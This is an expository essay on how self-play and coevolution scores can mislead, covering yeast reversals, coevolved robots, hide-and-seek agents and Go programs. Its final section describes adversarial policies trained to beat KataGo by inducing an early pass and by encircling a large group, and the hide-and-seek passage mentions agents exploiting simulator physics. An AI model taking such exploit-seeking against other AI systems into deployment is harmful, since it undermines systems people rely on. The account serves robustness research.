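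In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, Greig and Ono (2021) reason that yeast gain nothing from making a toxin when all their competitors are immune. That explains why selection did not preserve the toxin, but Buskirk and colleagues' experiments suggest a more specific cause for its loss. They found that neither carrying the virus nor making the toxin measurably reduced the yeast's fitness, but that mutant viruses outcompeted the original inside a single cell. When they started several lines with both versions in the same cell, and repeatedly regrew each line from one cell to minimise competition between cells, every line lost the ability to kill.

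So selection was acting on both the yeast and the virus. The yeast became better at growing, and the virus became better at spreading within the cell while losing abilities that mattered only in competition with earlier yeast. Competition among the yeast at generation 1,000 could not have revealed this weakness, because they no longer made the toxin.

The choice of fixed opponent also matters a great deal here. The Late clone often does worse against the Early clone with its virus, but consistently does better against the Early clone without it. Both opponents are frozen ancestors that differ only in the virus.

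### How unusual the yeast result is

Clear reversals along a single line of descent seem to be rare. Paquin and Adams reported one in yeast decades earlier, in a much-cited experiment, but Buskirk and colleagues argue that the experiment compared lineages living at the same time. The four reported takeovers happened within 245 generations, which is too fast for them to have followed one another, because even the strongest known mutation for those conditions would need at least 150 generations to take over. Buskirk and colleagues therefore regard their own case as the only established one.

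The changes that can make an evolved population lose to its ancestor may be more common than this one case. Among 142 populations from the same experiment, about half had lost or weakened their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10% had lost both killing and immunity. Buskirk and colleagues worked out the full sequence of competitions in only one population, so it isn't clear how many of the others would lose to the ancestor.

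Even in the bacterial experiment, fitness advantages often fail to add up, though less severely, according to *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* by Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025). They put five beneficial mutations from the experiment's early generations into the ancestral strain, singly and in pairs, and ran competitions in which one strain started at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture. In about 80% of the pairs of strains, the size of the advantage depended on the starting ratio. Usually a strain's advantage shrank as it became more common.

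Much of this comes from the food running out. The advantage a fast grower builds up in a day is the difference in growth rates multiplied by the time until the glucose is gone, and that time is shorter when fast growers make up most of the population. Take a strain that grows 1.7 times as fast as its rival, and suppose that the population multiplies 100-fold each day. If the fast strain is rare, its rival multiplies 100-fold while it multiplies $100^{1.7} \approx 2{,}500$-fold, a 25-fold gain on the rival. If it is common, it multiplies 100-fold while the rival multiplies 15-fold, a gain of less than seven-fold. (A single mutation has a much smaller effect than this.)

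In this simple model the faster grower wins from every starting ratio, so running out of food can change the size of a lead but can't make A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Ascensao and colleagues report violations of transitivity in a weaker sense, where one strain's advantage over another differs from what each strain's results against a third predict. The differences were typically around 20% per daily cycle in either direction, or about 3% per generation, which is as large as many of the gains measured in these experiments.

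Earlier work on the same bacteria found no departures from transitivity. The newer study counted cells more precisely and looked at very uneven mixtures, where these effects are easiest to see, so the two results are probably compatible.

In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that early results were highly informative about which strains won in the end, even though fitness depends this much on the competitors. They pooled about 300 natural yeast strains and let them compete in six different media, with 20 replicates each, for up to about 720 generations. Every strain that made up at least 1% of any replicate at the end had been in the top 5% for fitness over the first few transfers.

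The order within that top group was much less predictable. In one medium, different strains won in different replicates, and one strain apparently acquired a strongly beneficial mutation when the strain made up less than a thousandth of the population.

There are two reasons not to read this as evidence that cycles don't matter. Most strains disappeared before they had time to adapt, so a slow starter had little chance to overtake. Khristich and colleagues also deliberately left out killer strains, which removed the mechanism that produced the reversal in Buskirk and colleagues' yeast.

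### A prisoner's dilemma with offspring

Mean relative fitness can also stay at 1 while absolute fitness falls steeply. The earlier example with prison terms gave only the start and end of such a decline, but we can use replicator dynamics to follow it generation by generation.

Suppose that individuals meet at random and their payoffs are numbers of offspring. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

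$$W_C = 3x, \qquad W_D = 5x + (1-x) = 1 + 4x.$$

Defectors are always ahead, by $1 + x$, so they always spread. The population's mean payoff is

$$\bar W = x\,W_C + (1-x)\,W_D = 1 + 3x - x^2,$$

which falls steadily from 3 to 1 as $x$ goes from 1 to 0. The following table starts with 99% cooperators.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean payoff | Relative fitness of cooperators | Relative fitness of defectors | Mean relative fitness |
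|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 2.99 | 0.99 | 1.66 | 1 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 2.87 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 8 | 58.0% | 2.40 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 10 | 25.4% | 1.70 | 0.45 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.2% | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 |

Defectors earn more than cooperators in every generation, so they stay above average even as their payoff falls from nearly 5 to about 1. It falls because they have fewer and fewer cooperators to exploit.

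Fisher's theorem still holds while this happens. Between generations 8 and 9, the shift towards defectors would raise the mean payoff by 0.25 if each type's payoff stayed the same. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the mean by 0.57, so it falls by 0.32 overall. Over the whole takeover, Frank and Slatkin's split gives

$$1 - 3 = (5 - 3) + (1 - 5) = 2 - 4.$$

A lone defector among cooperators gains 2 over what they get, but a population of defectors gets 4 less than that lone defector did.

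Defection is the better reply to any fixed opponent, because switching to it raises the payoff from 3 to 5 against a cooperator and from 0 to 1 against a defector. A test against any frozen mixture of the two would therefore show steady progress as defection spread, but it wouldn't measure how well the population does as a whole, and the average payoff would be falling.

The decline can stop before the worst outcome. Grafen analyzes the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves share it or give way. With his payoffs, hawks spread until they make up half the population, when both types do equally well and selection stops. If a fraction $h$ of the population are hawks, the average payoff from the game is $1.25 - 2.5h^2$, which falls from 1.225 at 10% hawks to 0.625 at 50%. Mean fitness stays at 1 throughout because he keeps the population size constant.

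### Fixed by division, fixed by cancellation

Mean relative fitness is constant because biologists divide each fitness value by the population mean, whereas the average self-play score in a symmetric zero-sum game is constant because wins and losses cancel.

Smith and colleagues describe a version of relative fitness that subtracts the mean growth rate instead of dividing by the mean, so its average is 0 rather than 1. The choice of constant doesn't matter, but whether rescaling discards information does. In the prisoner's dilemma, dividing by the mean removes evidence that the mean fell from 3 to 1, though counting offspring would recover it. In self-play, the average payoff was already zero before any rescaling, so there is no such information to recover.

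An individual's score remains useful in both settings. Under replicator dynamics, a policy that scores above zero in a symmetric zero-sum game spreads, just as a strain with relative fitness above 1 does. Both measures depend on the current competitors. For example, the Late yeast would have had a relative fitness above 1 among Intermediate cells but below 1 as a rare type among Early cells.

Frank and Slatkin's split carries over to self-play as well. When a new policy $v'$ replaces $v$, the change in its score against copies of itself is

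$$u(v',v') - u(v,v) = \underbrace{u(v',v)}_{\text{gain against the old policy}} - \underbrace{u(v',v)}_{\text{loss as the opponent changes}} = 0.$$

In each round of the disc game, a gain of 0.5 was followed by a loss of 0.5. The gain and loss cancel in every symmetric zero-sum game, whatever the policies. They did not cancel in the prisoner's dilemma, where the loss was twice the gain, and in biology they cancel only under particular conditions, such as a constant population size.

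The closest biological match to self-play is therefore Kokko's population of 2 million, where the descendant gains 259,260 places and the ancestor loses exactly as many. But a biologist can also put the descendant alone in a fresh flask and count how many cells it produces. A chess program has no score until it plays an opponent, so its programmer has to choose one, and the yeast results show how much a measurement can depend on that choice.

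## Chasers and evaders: simulated robots and hide-and-seek

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that a group of species is as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one. This is surprising, because a group that has had longer to adapt to its environment should be less likely to die out. Van Valen proposed that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which also adapt and so offset its gains. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

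The *Red Queen effect* in training is similar. Each side's adaptation cancels the other's gains, so scores stay flat while behaviour changes. Real improvement is still possible. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) quotes an argument by Dawkins and Krebs that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than predators 40 million years ago were at catching theirs, but might still massacre the prey of that time. Biologists can't bring back ancient predators the way Buskirk and colleagues thawed their yeast, but programmers can save every generation of a simulated predator.

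### Why the two curves are ambiguous

In the mid-1990s Cliff and Miller evolved neural networks that steered simulated pursuers and evaders. The two groups evolved as separate populations, and each network's score depended on the opponents it met.

Let $s(c,e)$ be the score of chaser $c$ against evader $e$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the evader's score be $1 - s(c,e)$. If training replaces $c$ with $c'$ and $e$ with $e'$, the chasers' score changes by

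$$s(c',e') - s(c,e) = \underbrace{s(c',e) - s(c,e)}_{\text{change in the chaser}} + \underbrace{s(c',e') - s(c',e)}_{\text{change in the evader}}.$$

A training curve shows only the total change in Frank and Slatkin's split. If the chasers' score rises by 0.1, they may have gained 0.3 against the old evaders and lost 0.2 as the evaders improved. They may also have stayed the same while the evaders got worse, which can happen because selection depends only on results against the current chasers. Plotting the evaders' score as well doesn't help, since it is one minus the chasers' score.

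Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, give numbers that show how misleading the curve can be. They evolved 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots in simulation for 150,000 generations. A predator scored more the sooner it touched its prey, and the prey's score was one minus the predator's. Over the run, the predators' average score against the prey of their own generation went down. The next table gives predators' approximate scores when Simione and Nolfi matched saved generations with each other. (The 0.10 comes from the prey's reported score of 0.9.)

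| | Prey from generation 10,000 | Prey from generation 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Predators from generation 10,000 | – | 0.10 |
| Predators from generation 150,000 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Against the same later prey, the later predators score 0.25 and the earlier ones 0.10 (right-hand column). The later predators' score drops from 0.60 against earlier prey to 0.25 against later prey (bottom row). So the predators had improved, but their training curve fell because the prey's improvement outweighed theirs.

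### Playing against the other side's ancestors

Cliff and Miller addressed the ambiguity with a larger table of this kind, the CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponent") plot, which Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) describe in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*. During training, the program saves the best policy on each side in every generation. After training, the best chaser of each generation plays the best evader of that generation and of every earlier one, back to generation 0. Each result becomes a shaded cell, with one row per chaser and one column per evader.

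The ordinary training curve follows the diagonal of this table, where both players come from the same generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack point out that two cells are comparable only if one of the players is the same in both. Neighbouring cells on the diagonal have no player in common, so they can't be compared.

If both sides improve steadily, the shading changes smoothly away from the diagonal. Later chasers do better against any given evader, and each chaser does best against the oldest evaders. If the sides cycle, diagonal bands should appear. In the disc game, for instance, the result depends only on how many rounds separate the two versions, so cells at the same distance from the diagonal have the same shade.

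However, a perfectly regular cycle needn't produce such clean bands. Simione and Nolfi describe a loop in which each side has only two strategies. Suppose an evader dodges left or right and a chaser covers left or right, and the chaser wins if the two match. Whichever side has just lost then switches. Starting from left against left, the chasers play left, left, right, right and so on, while the evaders play left, right, right, left and so on. After eight rounds, the last four rows of the chasers' table look like this:

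| Chaser | Evader 1 (left) | 2 (right) | 3 (right) | 4 (left) | 5 (left) | 6 (right) | 7 (right) | 8 (left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (left) | win | loss | loss | win | win | | | |
| 6 (left) | win | loss | loss | win | win | loss | | |
| 7 (right) | loss | win | win | loss | loss | win | win | |
| 8 (right) | loss | win | win | loss | loss | win | win | loss |

The wins and losses form a chequerboard of small blocks.

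### Cycling and drift can look the same

Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 of these plots in published work. Ten had an irregular tartan pattern of lines and rectangles, eight showed progress, and four were nearly uniform and so showed no progress. None had regular diagonal bands. Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested that interpretation with rock-paper-scissors, where they could see what the policies were doing.

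In the first test, each policy was a set of three probabilities, one each for rock, paper and scissors. Two populations of 20 evolved against each other for 256 generations, with small mutations. Their strategies cycled regularly, about once every 40 generations. At generation 120, for example, the best player in one population always threw paper. The other population moved to scissors, the first replied with rock, and by about generation 165 the first was back to throwing paper 91% of the time. The plot had diagonal bands, but they became clear only after Cartlidge and Bullock blurred the image and picked out its edges.

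The second test used two populations of 25, and each policy was a small machine that chose its next throw according to the opponent's last one. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot had a tartan pattern. The best player in population A switched to paper eight times, and on six of those occasions the best player in population B had first switched to rock, as one would expect. Sometimes a population also made an unexpected switch for a good reason. At generation 48, for example, every member of A threw scissors and every member of B threw rock. A mutant in A that threw rock could then spread, because it drew while the rest of A lost.

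The third test used the same machines but no selection, so every policy was equally likely to reproduce however badly it played. The policies drifted randomly, and their plot also had a tartan pattern.

The two are hard to tell apart because a mutation in one of these machines tends to change either nothing or a great deal, so a population's best player often stays the same for several generations and then changes abruptly. If population A's best player keeps a strategy for 5 generations and population B's keeps one for 10, the plot contains a 5-by-10 rectangle of cells in a single shade, whether selection or chance causes the next change. The tartan pattern reflects how abruptly policies change, which depends on the machines and their mutations, and these were the same in the second and third tests.

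Cartlidge and Bullock could separate the two cases by looking at the strategies. One population's strategy helped to predict the other's in the cycling run but not in the drifting run. This comparison is easy with three possible throws but much harder with a robot's neural network, where nobody has a short list of strategies to check. Cartlidge and Bullock also present only one representative run for each test, so the tests show that either cause can produce a tartan plot, but not how often each one does.

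A further weakness is that these tables include only the best member of each generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that the result depends on the definition of "best", and that the rest of the population may be doing something different. They instead average the results of all pairings between members of two generations. For two populations of 25 over 256 generations, this requires 41 million contests, unless only a sample of generations is used, compared with about 78,000 for the original method, including those needed to find the best members.

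### Better against whom?

In *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), Miconi argues that much of the confusion about progress comes from not specifying the opponents. Suppose policy A beats everyone except Z, and Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but few people would call Z the better policy. Miconi therefore compares a new policy with its ancestors on a common set of opponents. *Local progress* means doing better than the ancestors against current opponents. *Historical progress* means doing better against all the opponents that training has produced so far, and *global progress* means doing better against the entire space of possible opponents.

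Selection directly produces only local progress. A programmer can also get historical progress by keeping old opponents in training, usually through a *hall of fame*, an archive of past champions that new policies must play against along with current opponents. With a hall of fame, a policy in the disc game could not circle the rim unnoticed, because it would eventually meet old opponents that it could no longer beat.

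Training against a hall of fame, an archive of past champions, doesn't guarantee global progress. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon discuss a 1998 experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved predator and prey robots with and without a hall of fame. The robots that trained with it were better at beating their own ancestors' opponents, as intended, but in some circumstances they lost to robots that had trained without it. Miconi attributes these losses to the archive making training conditions less and less varied. After 100 generations, a new champion makes up only about 1% of the archive, so it barely affects what the next generation has to learn. Simione and Nolfi add that policies can overfit to the archive.

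Training against ancestors also makes the ancestor table less informative, because the saved champions are no longer held-out opponents.

Miconi and Channon's own experiment shows how a population can lose a very good policy. They evolved jointed creatures made of 3D blocks, which competed to end up closer to a cube. Each creature faced only the current champion of the other population. The runs lasted 500 generations. They matched every tenth champion on one side with every tenth on the other, which took 2,500 contests instead of the 250,000 needed to match them all.

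In one run, the second population's champion at about generation 110 could beat every sampled champion from the first population, including those from nearly 400 generations later. It was soon replaced by a creature that got even closer to the cube against the opponent of the time, but later opponents in the first population found a way to beat the replacement. From then on, the first population's score rose because the second population had got worse.

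They then tested these champions against champions from a separate run. One population in that second run had produced three champions that beat every sampled opponent from their own run. In the wider test, however, this population's champions did much worse from about generation 100 onwards than those of a population in which no champion had a perfect record. A perfect record against opponents from the same run may just mean that those opponents were weak.

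Opponents from other runs are probably the best available stand-in for all possible opponents. Opponents from later in the same run are also new to the policy, but they descend from the ones it trained with, so they may have the same blind spots.

### Robots that keep improving

Simione and Nolfi tried to produce global progress by checking for it during training. In their Generalist algorithm, 10 of the 80 policies on one side evolve against 10 selected opponents for 100 generations. The algorithm then tests the evolved policies against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80 among the original policies and the 10 evolved ones. This step is likely to remove a policy that improved against its 10 training opponents by getting worse against the other 70. Machine learning researchers use a validation set in the same way, to catch a model that has merely memorised its training data.

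They compared this with a plain version in which every policy faced all 80 opponents and there was no separate check. Each method had five runs of 150,000 generations. To measure global progress, they tested predators and prey from different generations against the opponents of generation 150,000. With the Generalist method, predators kept getting measurably better until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000. With the plain version there was no sustained improvement on either side. (Five runs is a small number for these tests, so they could easily have missed slow improvement, including in the later generations of the Generalist runs.)

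The final Generalist robots were also tested against those from the plain version. The Generalist predators scored higher against the plain version's prey than against Generalist prey. Since the predators were the same in both tests, the difference shows that the Generalist prey were harder to catch. The matching test, which kept the Generalist prey the same and changed the predators, shows that the Generalist predators were better hunters.

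Simione and Nolfi also measured the complexity of the robots' behaviour by how much a robot's speed and turning varied from one moment to the next. In the Generalist runs, complexity rose with performance against the final opponents, with correlations of 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey. In the plain runs, the correlations were close to zero. Two quantities that both rise over time will usually correlate, so the high correlations are weak evidence that complex behaviour made the robots better. The results do suggest that the robots in the plain runs were not slowly acquiring skills that the performance tests had missed.

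*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares a newer version of the Generalist method with three methods based on archives:

- Archive stores the best policy from every generation and draws training opponents from the store at random.
- Maxsolve* limits the store to 25,000 policies and removes those that do no better than another stored policy against opponents from every period.
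- Archive* has ten populations fill a shared store, so that the opponents are more varied.

Each method had 10 runs of 75 billion simulation steps. The robots were 17 cm across and moved in a walled arena of 3 by 3 metres, and the prey could move slightly faster than the predators. At the end, the best predator from each of the 40 runs competed against the best prey from every run.

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
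|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All predators in this table faced the same 40 prey and all prey faced the same 40 predators, so the differences between methods can't come from easier opponents.

All four methods made global progress in the long run, judging by tests against opponents from later generations. But only the Generalist robots improved in every period, while the others sometimes got worse before improving again. This is a better result for archives than Nolfi and Floreano's in 1998. It isn't clear that the archives caused the improvement, because the newer experiment also used a different training algorithm, which keeps some momentum from earlier updates and so may help policies retain skills they learned against old opponents. The experiment also didn't include a run without any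 safeguard for comparison. The Generalist method and both studies of it come from the same institute in Rome, and both studies used predators and prey, so a test by another group in a different game would be useful.

Even the Generalist champions had weaknesses. One of the predators was generally effective, but a prey robot could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. Global progress in these studies means better average performance against many opponents, and a robot can improve on this measure while still being highly exploitable.

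### Hide-and-seek

The robots in these experiments had small networks, with 25 internal units in the 2025 study. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, trained much larger networks, with 1.6 million parameters, to play hide-and-seek. The simulated world had walls, movable boxes and ramps, and one to three hiders played against one to three seekers. Players could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

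A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody scored. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider received 1 if no seeker could see any hider, and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. If the hiders stay out of sight for a share $q$ of those steps, each hider's total is

$$144\,(2q - 1),$$

and each seeker's total is minus that. (There was also a penalty for leaving the play area.) Both reward curves therefore show the same quantity, $q$. All players on both teams used the same network, so its average reward over the two roles was zero at every stage of training, apart from penalties.

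Baker and colleagues gave no reward for using objects, but the teams learned to use them anyway.

| Strategy | Team that learned it | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | from the start |
| Building shelters from locked boxes | hiders | about 25 million |
| Using ramps to get over the walls | seekers | about 100 million |
| Moving ramps away and locking them | hiders | about 110 million |
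| Riding on top of a box to the shelter | seekers | about 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | hiders | later |

In the fifth strategy, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and moved the box while standing on it. They could do this because the simulation let players propel themselves without touching the ground.

A new strategy usually puts pressure on the other team, but the reward doesn't reliably swing towards the team that learned it. In the last change, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes against surfing. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked every box. Consistent with this, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than single hiders did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

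The reward was also a poor guide to when training was finished. Baker and colleagues had believed that the ramp defence would be the last new strategy, but box surfing emerged about 270 million episodes later. Someone who stopped training at 200 million episodes would have had no reason to expect another strategy.

Baker and colleagues instead tracked the changes by measuring how far players moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. When the hiders learned to build shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. These measurements can reveal a new strategy even if the two teams' gains cancel out in the reward. But they don't show whether the new behaviour is better, and someone has to know which objects to track. The list of strategies doesn't show improvement either. Each strategy counters the one before it, but so does each switch between left and right in the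 dodging game. Only matches against older versions could rule out that a later team had lost an earlier skill.

The sequence also depended on the training setup. Fewer of the strategies appeared when there was less random variation in the world's layout. The usual setup updated the network on batches of 64,000 short stretches of play and needed 132 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach the ramp defence. Training with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it.

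To measure skill outside the game, Baker and colleagues tested whether training in hide-and-seek helped with other tasks in the same simulated world, including remembering objects that had gone out of sight, navigating and building things. They trained the hide-and-seek policies further on each task and compared them with policies that started from scratch and with policies that had first been rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations, with no opponents. On several tasks, the hide-and-seek policies learned faster or reached a higher final score, but the differences were not drastic.

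This is evidence, which the reward curves could not have provided, that some of what the policies learned was useful beyond beating each other. It is harder to tell how much they learned. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills were too entangled in the network for further training to easily use them separately. A small gain on a new task could therefore mean that the policy has little general skill, or that it has more than this kind of test can detect.

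## Go: self-play ratings and outside tests

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They score by surrounding territory and capture stones by surrounding them. Programs that began with random moves and learned from self-play have beaten the best human players, which is the strongest evidence that a rising self-play rating can reflect real progress.

### AlphaGo Zero against older programs

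In March 2016 AlphaGo Lee, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned only from games against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winners of self-play games, which makes the next search stronger. Part of what the network learns therefore comes from looking ahead under the rules of Go, which don't change during training. This may be one reason self-play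 works so much better in Go than in the disc game.

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating climbed smoothly during its first run, which lasted three days and 4.9 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol, after 36 hours, and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it in a tournament with older programs, including AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

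| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |

The 327-point gap between the top two programs implies that AlphaGo Zero would win 87% of their games. In a separate match it won 89 out of 100, even though the programs had two hours each instead of five seconds per move. So the rating difference predicted results between these two programs well. The older programs were also held-out opponents, since AlphaGo Zero had trained only against itself.

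Accuracy at predicting professionals' moves is another absolute measure, but it can rank programs differently from their games against each other. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within its first day of training.

### What a promotion is worth

During training, AlphaGo Zero used a test to decide which network should generate the self-play games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best and took over if it won at least 55% of them (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*).

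A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 35$$

If each of 100 successive promotions adds about 35 Elo points, the rating rises by about 3,500 points, and under the Elo model the last network is favoured over the first by about 500 million to one. This is a chained rating like the one in the disc game, so it has the same weakness if the networks' strengths are partly cyclic.

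Even without cycles, a network can pass the test by chance. Suppose training has stopped working and each new network is exactly as strong as the current best. It wins 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. To pass, it must win at least 220, about two standard deviations above the average, which happens in roughly one test out of forty. The next table gives the chance of passing for networks that are slightly better or worse.

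| True win rate against the current best | True gain in Elo points | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | −14 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.6% |
| 52% | 14 | 12% |
| 55% | 35 | 52% |

The promotion test is good at keeping out worse networks, but it overstates the progress of the networks that pass. A network with a true win rate of 52% must win at least 55% of its test games to be promoted. If it passes, its chained rating rises by at least 35 Elo points, although its real gain is 14.

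The errors can add up because there are so many tests. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run had 3.1 million training steps, enough for about 3,100 tests. If the network had not improved, we would expect about 80 promotions by luck, which would add roughly 2,800 points to a chained rating. Such luck can't explain AlphaGo Zero's results against older programs, and Silver and colleagues calculated its ratings from separate evaluation games.

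DeepMind didn't use the test in its next program, AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version for self-play. They rated its progress in tournaments between saved versions and one outside program per game: Stockfish for chess, Elmo for shogi (Japanese chess) and AlphaGo Lee for Go. They fixed the outside program's rating at its published value. This anchors the scale but doesn't protect against cycles.

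After training, AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games to Stockfish and 8 of 100 shogi games to Elmo. In Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. That result corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, but with only 100 games the true win rate could be between about 50% and 70%. Either way, a promotion test evidently wasn't necessary for self-play to make progress.

### ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

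Tian and colleagues at Facebook rebuilt AlphaZero as an open-source program called ELF OpenGo, mostly keeping its training settings. They calculated a chained rating from saved versions 50,000 training steps apart, and again from versions 25,000 steps apart. The second chain covered the same training run with twice as many links, but gave higher ratings. If rating differences were additive, including more intermediate versions wouldn't change the total.

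They also had the versions play a full tournament and rated each one against an equilibrium mixture of all of them, a method called *Nash averaging*. This rating fell noticeably between steps 300,000 and 400,000, while the chained rating mostly kept rising. So the network had lost some skill that comparisons with its immediate predecessor did not show.

Outside tests nonetheless showed that ELF OpenGo was very strong. An early prototype won all 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, who had no time limit. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source program, by 980 games to 18. The final version was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. The chained rating exaggerated the gains and hid some losses, but most of the improvement was real.

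Leela Zero was a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero, including its promotion test. Posts by Go players in the forum thread *LZ's progression* (2018) suggest that its chained rating was also inflated. A user called Vargo listed 11 promotions from April and May 2018, in which the new network won between 54% and 59% of its games. Multiplying the odds gives the last network an expected win rate of 93% against the one before the first promotion. In a 100-game match between the two, it won 78.

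The margin of error on that match is about 8 percentage points, so bad luck in the match is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. The predicted lead was about 455 Elo points, and the measured lead was about 220, or 20 points per promotion. A 20-point gain corresponds to a win rate of 53%, which is plausible if luck helped many of the networks to pass. ez4u, another user in the thread, noted that 400-game tests leave a lot to luck but that the threshold had still helped to produce stronger and stronger networks.

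The same thread includes a more worrying comparison with ELF OpenGo. Over a few days, Leela Zero's rating rose by about 150 points against its own predecessors, while ELF's win rate against it went from 93% to 94%. If the 150 points had carried over to games against ELF, ELF's win rate should have fallen to about 85%. The user who pointed this out suggested that the cause might be chance, a change in playing conditions, or Leela Zero's style becoming more like ELF's. These are hobbyists' reports of a few matches, so they are a reason to run a proper test rather than a reliable measurement.

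Leela Zero's rating wasn't purely a product of its own self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the program KataGo, reports that Leela Zero trained at various points on data from ELF's stronger networks. KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF in one match and 254 of 400 in another, for leads of 81 and 96 Elo points, each give or take about 36.

The outside opponents in these tests were not all independent of the programs they tested. AlphaGo Master, ELF, Leela Zero and KataGo all combined similar networks with similar searches and learned largely from self-play, so they could share a weakness that none of them had learned to exploit. The human professionals were independent, but they were trying to win by playing good Go rather than by looking for such a weakness.

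### A policy that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained policies solely to beat KataGo, by then the strongest publicly available Go program. They call such a policy an *adversary* and its opponent, a frozen copy of KataGo, the *victim*. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against the victim.

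The adversary also used search, but it predicted KataGo's moves with KataGo's own network, whereas a program in ordinary self-play searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights, and during the game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

A new adversary plays almost randomly and would lose every game against a full-strength opponent, so it would have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

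Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers easily stopped this attack by preventing KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

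A second adversary, trained against the protected version, found a much more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches. Wang and colleagues measure this in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. They estimate that with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

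| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows come from only 50 games each. More search helps, but at 10 million visits a move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the result at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. Timbers and colleagues also suggested measuring how much training an attacker needs. The ring attack took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, far more than the passing trick took.

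KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary is not a good Go player and loses to human amateurs. No single Elo rating can describe all these results. The adversary's games against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, one of the strongest players in the world, while its games against amateurs would put it below the amateurs.

The final adversary did well against the last version of KataGo's network and against one from about a quarter of the way through training, when neither version used search, but not against a still earlier version. So against at least one opponent, a later, stronger KataGo does worse than an earlier, weaker one. Results against ordinary opponents would not reveal this weakness.

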